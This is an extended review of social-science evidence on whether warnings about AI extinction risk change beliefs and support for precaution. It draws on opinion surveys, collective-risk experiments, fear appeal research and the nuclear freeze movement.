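Other researchers have asked the same people for their views before and after a message. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports an early example, with 500 American and Dutch adults in ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they read an article or watched a video. Awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the article or video, with an average of 40%. Videos raised awareness more than articles did. The study did not check how long the change lasted.

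Arguments by themselves may change opinion less. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people by the research group AI Impacts. Arguments for AI risk raised estimates of its likelihood by an average of 1.3%. When participants also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. Whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button significantly affected both their first estimate and how far it changed. Because the answer format affected the estimates, such a small rise is weak evidence that arguments change opinion.

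*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after an event about the message of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At the event, held at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who put counterarguments to him, and took questions from the audience.

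The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Participants chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but that is only one range up from 40–60%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants did not change their answer.

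Newcomers changed most:

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from just two people. The pattern among everyone else makes sense, since people who have already read the arguments learn less from hearing them again.

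The closest measure here to issue priority is agreement with the *Statement on AI Risk*. It had little room to rise, because 93% of the audience already agreed before the talk; afterwards, 96% did. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, or by about 11 people. This was a very unusual audience, since only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey.

The study had no control group, but this matters less than it would over several months, since little else could have changed people's minds in an hour. A bigger worry is that people may have answered out of politeness. When they see the same questions again right after a talk, they can guess which answers the speaker hopes for, even in an anonymous poll. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-authored the study.

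The event is still evidence that not everyone recoils from a message this stark, since none of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject lowered their estimate. But people who would recoil from the phrase "everyone dies" were unlikely to attend a talk with that title.

A pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach* asked 100 people whether their views had changed after about three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks from AI. Of these participants, 79% said they were more concerned, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These shares are larger than the 40% of participants in the study of videos and articles who showed a measured rise in awareness, and the 33% of the Harvard audience who raised their estimates. The materials and questions differed, but asking people directly whether a message affected them also encourages them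 to say yes.

### Who signs a petition

Campaigners ultimately care about what people do. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest.

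This trial looks like the strongest evidence so far that extinction messages are poor at mobilizing people. It involved more than asking people which message they prefer, and more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, describes a plan to show different messages to different people across eight conditions. If the trial kept that design and the groups were equal in size, each had about 430 people.

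The top harm scored exactly 100 on the index, which suggests that the scores are relative, so a score of 14 need not mean that only 14% of people would act. Like the American ranking of messages, a relative index can't show whether reading about extinction made people more or less willing to act than reading nothing. The petition figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show whether readers of the extinction message signed less often.

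The essay is also not fully reliable on other people's work. It says Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction messages fail because a story needs a hero, a victim or someone to rescue, but their point was that people have no personal experience of such a danger. The argument about stories would make shared fate itself the problem, because if everyone dies, there is no survivor to root for. But a warning describes deaths that people can still prevent, so everyone now alive is someone to rescue.

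According to the essay, the trial linked action to anger, to harm expected soon and to concern for others, especially those for whom people feel responsible. The first two probably count against extinction messages, because people may not know whom to blame and the danger seems far off. Concern for others could help such messages, since a parent who believes that everyone will die must also believe that her children will.

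The essay argues that the same pattern holds outside the trial. It compares a London protest by the campaign group PauseAI, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which drew over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak evidence of which cause people care about more, because marching takes most of a day rather than the minute needed to sign a petition. The town's residents were also opposing one specific project, which they succeeded in stopping.

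### The missing comparison

The experiments that included extinction or catastrophe differ so much in design that their effects can't simply be averaged:

| Test | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Other messages | Appeal | Last of six themes |
| Engagious | Other parts of a script | Appeal | Best placed last |
| Bingaman and colleagues | No message | Support for precaution | Support for AI development 3 points lower |
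| Hoes and Gilardi | No message | Mainly judged likelihood | Up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
| Oxford articles | No message | Judged likelihood, support for precaution | Both rose |
| *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* | Earlier answers | Judged likelihood | Up 6.8 points |
| AI Impacts survey | Earlier answers | Judged likelihood | Up 1.3%, but more falls than rises with counterarguments |
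| Kestin and Soares | Earlier answers | Judged likelihood, issue priority | Up 6.4 points; agreement up from 93% to 96% |
| Social Change Lab trial | Other harms | Willingness to act | Lowest score |

Extinction messages do badly when compared with other messages, but they usually raise how likely people think extinction is when compared with no message or with earlier answers. These findings are compatible, because someone can find a warning about jobs more compelling and still think extinction more likely after a warning about it. Personal concern is the least studied outcome, although most theories about shared fate try to explain it. One pilot asked people whether they felt more concerned, but that is a weak substitute for measuring worry.

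None of these experiments varied how many people shared a risk while keeping each person's own risk fixed. Extinction seems less likely and more remote to most people than losing a job, so extinction messages scoring low is not evidence that people take comfort from sharing a danger. If headlines about catastrophe make people think it is more likely, that also doesn't show that a threat to everyone is more alarming than a threat to the reader alone.

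People's rankings of the themes also count against the idea that a message is weaker when the danger is shared. Americans often chose messages about inequality and mental health problems as the least compelling, though these harms affect only some people. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which can kill huge numbers of people together, did better. In Britain, the top score went to environmental harms, which can affect whole communities. However, the themes differ in too many other ways to rule out a smaller effect of sharing.

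Researchers can vary one feature of a message at a time. In 2023, Choi described the effects of AI as either near or distant, and found that people perceived more risk, but no more benefit, when the effects were described as near. This supports the view that remoteness matters. In a similar test of shared-fate framing, the message would have to describe what happens to other people as well as to the reader.

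Such a test would also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups at the usual significance level, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each. For a difference of 0.1, that is 1,570 people per group. The Oxford experiment had roughly 300 per group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. The third study by Hoes and Gilardi had about 1,200 per group if they divided participants evenly, enough to detect a difference of about 0.11. An experiment on shared fate would need to be only slightly larger than that to detect a difference of 0.1.

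## Whether a common danger wins support for precaution

The trials of AI messages mostly measured what people believe, and people can believe something without giving anything up. Precaution usually requires some sacrifice, and when a danger is common to everyone, each person's sacrifice also protects people who make none. Someone can therefore worry a great deal about a common danger and still leave others to make the sacrifices needed to prevent it.

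### Six players and a common loss

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues devised a game to test whether groups would pay to avert a loss that threatened all their members. They put 180 students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and never got that money back. If a group collected at least €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it, with a probability of 90% in ten groups, 50% in another ten and 10% in the rest.

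A fair share of the target was €20 per player.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Expected money if everyone pays €20 | Expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Groups cooperated more when the danger was greater. With so few groups, the difference between five successes and one could be chance, but the difference between five and none probably isn't. At a 10% risk, the players were right not to pay, since paying would have cost them more on average than the danger did. The failures at 90% are more troubling, because the players knew that disaster was nearly certain if they fell short. Half the groups still missed the target, although paying a fair share would have left each player with five times as much on average as doing nothing.

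### When paying is in a player's own interest

Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, give the condition for a player to prefer a group that pays to one that doesn't. If *a* is the starting money, *c* the player's contribution, *p* the chance of loss and *q* the share of savings lost, then

*U*(*a* − *c*) ≥ (1 − *p*)*U*(*a*) + *pU*((1 − *q*)*a*)

where *U* is the value the player places on a sum of money. For someone who cares only about the average amount, this reduces to *c* ≤ *pqa*. In Milinski's game *q* is 1 and *a* is €40, so the most that such a player would give is €36, €20 or €4, depending on the risk.

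That condition compares everyone paying with nobody paying, but a player controls only her own money. Nobody can raise €120 out of €40, so if she expects the others to give nothing, she should give nothing too. Suppose the group's chance of success is *s*<sub>1</sub> if she pays and *s*<sub>0</sub> if she doesn't. Paying is worthwhile for her only if

(*a* − *c*)(1 − *p* + *ps*<sub>1</sub>) > *a*(1 − *p* + *ps*<sub>0</sub>)

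At a 90% risk, if the group would certainly fail without her €20, she should pay as long as there is more than about an 11% chance that the others will do their part. If they will reach the target without her, she should keep her money. In a population of millions, her contribution hardly changes the chance of success (*s*<sub>1</sub> ≈ *s*<sub>0</sub>), so a purely selfish person would almost never pay.

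At a 90% risk, even a selfish player who distrusts the others should vote for a rule that makes all six players pay €20. This may be one reason why a large majority of Americans back independent safety standards for AI while few people do anything about the danger themselves. A standard binds every company, and respondents can approve of it in a poll without giving anything up.

Milinski's game varied how likely the loss was, not whether people would suffer it together, so it can't show how sharing a fate affects cooperation. Waichman and colleagues came a little closer. In some groups, every player stood to lose 75% of their savings. In others, three stood to lose 90% and three only 60%. The groups with unequal losses succeeded more often, and in most of the successful ones everybody paid about the same amount. By the formula above, the players with less to lose should have stopped at about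 €16, so some of them paid more than their own stake justified. Cooperation evidently doesn't require equal exposure to a danger. However, one event threatened the whole group in both versions, so the experiment compares equal with unequal losses rather than common with independent risks.

Larger groups may find it harder to cooperate. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, 60% of six-player groups reached the target in their first game, compared with 33% of 18-player groups. With only about 15 groups of each size, the difference could easily be due to chance, and results from groups this small may not apply to a whole country.

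### Not knowing where the limit is

In Milinski's game everyone knew that €120 was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when nobody knows how much is enough. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost about €15.

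When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, the obvious solution was for each of the ten players to buy 15. If the other nine had done so, the last player's 15 chips would cost her €6 and save her €15. In the other version, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel picked it after everyone had paid. Each chip beyond the hundredth reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the bonus. But the group had only 100 cheap chips, so each additional chip cost its buyer €1 for a return of 20 cents, even though it was worth €2 to the group as a whole.

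When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, but none of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold did. For 16 of those 20, the loss was certain. For the other four, it was at least 80% likely, and the spin of the wheel resulted in a loss each time. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some groups could be anything from €10 to €20, did not make groups worse at avoiding it.

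Before they paid, players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, though neither was binding. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than groups that did, but bought about half as many chips. When only the threshold was uncertain, players pledged an average of 15.8 chips and bought 7.7, and 82% of them broke their pledges. A poll taken after the pledges would have found strong support for precaution in groups that then failed to reach the threshold.

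Later experiments suggest that the amount of uncertainty matters. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would survive a small amount of uncertainty but collapse above a certain level, and their results supported this. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered most when players didn't know the odds of each possible threshold. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to pay and to share the cost fairly.

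Extinction risk from AI resembles this last and hardest case. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control, and experts don't agree on the odds. Each company or country can therefore believe that one more step is probably safe. The analogy fits companies and governments better than it fits the public, who don't decide how far AI development goes. But it suggests that a warning could persuade everyone that extinction would be terrible without removing the main obstacle to cooperation.

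In *We care, but delegate*, Capezzone, Conzo and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in two Italian experiments, one with a nationally representative sample and one in a laboratory with real money. Some participants saw a video podcast about the natural disasters that climate change could bring to Italy. The video made them more concerned, more convinced that people ought to contribute and more generous to environmental charities, but it didn't make them contribute more in a version of Milinski's game.

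Capezzone and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to fear that others wouldn't pay. People who trusted institutions more tended to donate more, but as the game went on they expected less of others and, to a lesser extent, gave less themselves. The researchers think these people tend to delegate the problem to institutions. In the laboratory, the podcast also caused hormonal changes that the researchers interpret as a "flight" response. But if participants had simply been avoiding the subject, they should have donated less too.

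Talking may help when a group starts to lose hope. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a climate game for groups of 3, 7 or 11 in which some players could tell one another how they felt and how they thought the group was doing. This very limited communication made people less likely to give up when the group was close to failing.

### Fear and a workable response

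Players who think the others won't pay lack efficacy, the belief that a measure would work and that they can help bring it about. The best-known account of why efficacy matters for frightening messages is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, a listener first judges how severe a danger is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial, she ignores the message. If it frightens her, she considers whether there is an effective response and whether she could carry it out. She deals with the danger if she believes both, and otherwise deals with her fear by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever raised it.

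A smoker who reads about lung cancer and knows of a clinic that helps people quit might make an appointment. Another smoker, who has failed to quit six times, might decide that the research is exaggerated. Terror management theory also predicts denial, but the second smoker's denial comes from helplessness, so a credible remedy should prevent it.

In 2000, Witte and Mike Allen combined about 100 studies and found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with a strong message about efficacy, and provoked the most defensiveness when they didn't. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues reanalysed the few experiments that had properly varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. They found that more threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. When efficacy was low, the estimated effect of threat was negative but could have been due to chance.

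The largest of these analyses, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, is more favourable to frightening messages. Across 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who received one was further in the intended direction than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of those without one (0.43 against 0.21), but both kinds worked, and the team found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

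All three analyses found that efficacy helps. They differ mainly on whether fear without efficacy does harm, and there is little evidence that it does. An average can hide a minority who turn away, and journals may have rejected studies that found no effect, but if denial were the usual reaction to a frightening message, an analysis of this size should have found it.

How well these results carry over to AI is less clear, because most fear appeals concern health and ask for something a person can do alone, such as getting vaccinated or wearing a condom. Tannenbaum's team also found that fear appeals worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone can only support measures that others must carry out, so she needs to believe that safety rules would work and that governments could enforce them. According to Capezzone and colleagues, research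 on climate messages has found that this kind of belief in collective efficacy matters most when fear is strong. The hopeful AI article, which apparently made regulation look more effective, fits that pattern.

### What people expect at the end of the world

Many people already believe that everyone's fate is sealed, so their opinions can also help show whether expecting a common end goes with support for precaution. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about such beliefs through six pilot studies, then gave it to 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline or evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% expected the end within their lifetime. The researchers chose the sample for its religious variety, so this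 isn't a precise national estimate.

The questionnaire measured five beliefs about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Billet and colleagues then randomly assigned each person to one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it. According to Felton, the extreme measures were spending 10% of America's GDP, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

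| Belief | What went with it |
|---|---|
| The end is near | Seeing risks as more severe; more support for extreme measures |
| Humans will cause it | Seeing risks as more severe; more support for extreme measures |
| Divine forces will cause it | Less support for extreme measures |
| I have some control over it | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme measures |
| It will be good | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme measures |

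People who expect the world to end soon supported more drastic action than others did. UC Irvine's account of the research points out that this contradicts an older view that such believers have short time horizons. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were.

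The link in the last row of the table is surprising, because people who look forward to the end have little reason to prevent it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that the researchers were also puzzled. The link remained after they accounted for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. The choice of measures may explain this. Overthrowing the government is an unusual precaution, and it might appeal to someone who thinks the present order deserves to fall. Support for independent safety testing could well follow a different pattern.

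The study has two other limits. It measured beliefs and attitudes at the same time, so it can't show that one caused the other. People also meant different things by "the end of the world". In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explains that some meant human extinction, while others meant the collapse of civilisation or a transformation that might end in utopia. Those who expect the righteous to survive don't expect everyone to share the same fate.

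### Fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. It can look like calm or despair, and it reduces support for precaution without making the danger seem less likely. For example, a man might put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and think strict rules would cut it to 5%. His neighbour might put it at 99% and think the same rules would cut it to 98%. She is probably far more frightened, but she expects the rules to lower the risk by one percentage point, while he expects them to lower it by five.

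Billet and colleagues' results are consistent with this reasoning. Belief in a divine cause was associated with less support for action, and belief in personal control with more. The historian Matthew Gabriele draws a similar contrast in Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*. He suggests that Calvinists, who believe in predestination, might think nothing can be done about the end, whereas Catholic and Orthodox Christians could hope to delay it by reforming the world or supporting a divinely anointed king. Both groups expected an end that nobody on Earth would escape. Gabriele offers this only as a first thought, and he adds that most medieval peasants worried more about their crops.

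DW also reports that people who see no collective future tend to be less willing to back measures that affect everyone, such as tax rises to cut carbon emissions. This can be consistent with the finding that people who think the end is near want more action, despite the apparent conflict, because a near danger may still be avoidable and people who see no collective future have given up on avoiding it.

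Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) argues that people who profess to believe in an approaching end rarely do anything about it beyond posting on social media, which suggests that many are absorbed in make-believe. This is a useful warning about polls, and it applies to Billet and colleagues, who measured only what people said they would support. But a sincere fatalist wouldn't do anything either, so inaction alone can't show that a belief is insincere.

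A stark message about AI can encourage fatalism if listeners forget part of it. Someone who remembers only the second half of the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may conclude that the outcome is inevitable and that trying to prevent it is pointless.

### When a group might disappear

Social psychologists use the term "collective angst" for the worry people feel when their nation, religion or ethnic group seems in danger of disappearing. In 2010, Michael Wohl and colleagues reported four studies of it. French Canadians who felt more angst about the threat from English Canada were keener to strengthen their own group. Jewish participants reacted similarly when the researchers reminded them of the Holocaust. The prospect of extinction can therefore make people want to act rather than leave them indifferent, at least when it threatens a group they care about.

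*Will We Be Harmed, Will It Be Severe, Can We Protect Ourselves?* reports that Québécois felt this angst when they thought that a threat was likely to harm their group, that the harm would be severe and that the group couldn't protect itself. Low efficacy, the belief that they couldn't protect themselves, therefore went with more concern, but in the fear appeal model it makes people less likely to act on a danger. If both hold, telling people that nobody can control AI could make them more worried and less inclined to do anything useful about it.

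The wish to protect a group can also turn against outsiders. In the same research, angst about a possible terrorist attack increased non-Muslim Americans' prejudice against Muslims. Stefaniak and Wohl, in *In time, we will simply disappear*, found that reminders of demographic change could reduce white people's support for marginalised groups, if they saw race relations as a contest that only one side could win. (These participants feared losing their position rather than their lives.)

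But a threat of extinction doesn't always make people hostile. In *Extinction Threat and Reciprocal Threat Reduction*, researchers varied how well Israel seemed able to cope with a nuclear-armed Iran. The threat made Israelis less willing to compromise with Hamas but more willing to compromise with the Palestinian Authority. Perhaps they saw the Palestinian Authority as a possible partner against the greater danger, and Hamas as part of that danger.

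Unlike the groups in all these studies, humanity has no outsiders who would survive. This removes the most obvious target for hostility, but also one of the things that makes people feel they belong to a group. Some people still identify with humanity. In 2011, Nancy Buchan and colleagues reported an experiment in which people in six countries could put money into a local, national or worldwide fund. Those who identified more strongly with the world gave more to the worldwide fund, even allowing for how much they expected others to give. A threat to humanity might affect these people much as a threat to Quebec affects a Québécois. But most people feel closer to their country than to humanity, and they may hear a warning about everyone as a warning about their own nation. An American who hears it this way could decide that the safest course is to build AI before China does, the opposite of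 the precaution the warning was meant to encourage.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear war is the closest historical parallel, because many people in the 1980s expected it to kill them along with nearly everyone they knew. In 1987, the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research on how ordinary Americans thought about it. The typical person considered nuclear war fairly unlikely, expected to die if it happened and didn't report much worry. They favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons but did nothing to bring one about. The minority who campaigned were more likely to believe that ordinary citizens could make a difference. With nuclear war, as with AI, people could support precaution without thinking the danger likely, worrying much about it or taking action.

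The film *The Day After* tested whether a vivid depiction of the danger could change this. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. It showed missiles striking Kansas City and survivors dying slowly in the surrounding towns. Supporters of the freeze hoped it would convert viewers, and conservatives feared that it would.

Both sides overestimated how much the television film The Day After would change public opinion. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on defence. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after, and found that the film affected how much viewers thought and knew about nuclear war more than which policies they favoured. Most Americans already supported a nuclear freeze, so the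 film had limited room to increase support. It also offered viewers no remedy. Much of it follows people who survive the attack, so it wasn't a film about extinction.

President Reagan, who could do far more about nuclear war than other viewers, saw the film at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed." He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. A freeze supporter could have drawn the opposite lesson about the deterrent from the same scenes.

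The freeze movement peaked before the film appeared. In 1980, the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was easy to understand. In June 1982, as many as a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York. That November, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze on the ballot approved it, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution. The movement is clear evidence that a danger to nearly everyone can produce mass action when campaigners offer a specific remedy.

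But support for the freeze was conditional. Around seven in ten Americans favoured it in polls, but most opposed it when asked to suppose that the Soviet Union could cheat. Like players in Milinski's game, they would make a sacrifice if the others did too. The issue also didn't decide how they voted, as Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984.

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a nuclear freeze. In 1987, they signed a treaty to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Historians disagree about how much credit the freeze movement deserves, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and Reagan's supporters credited his military build-up.
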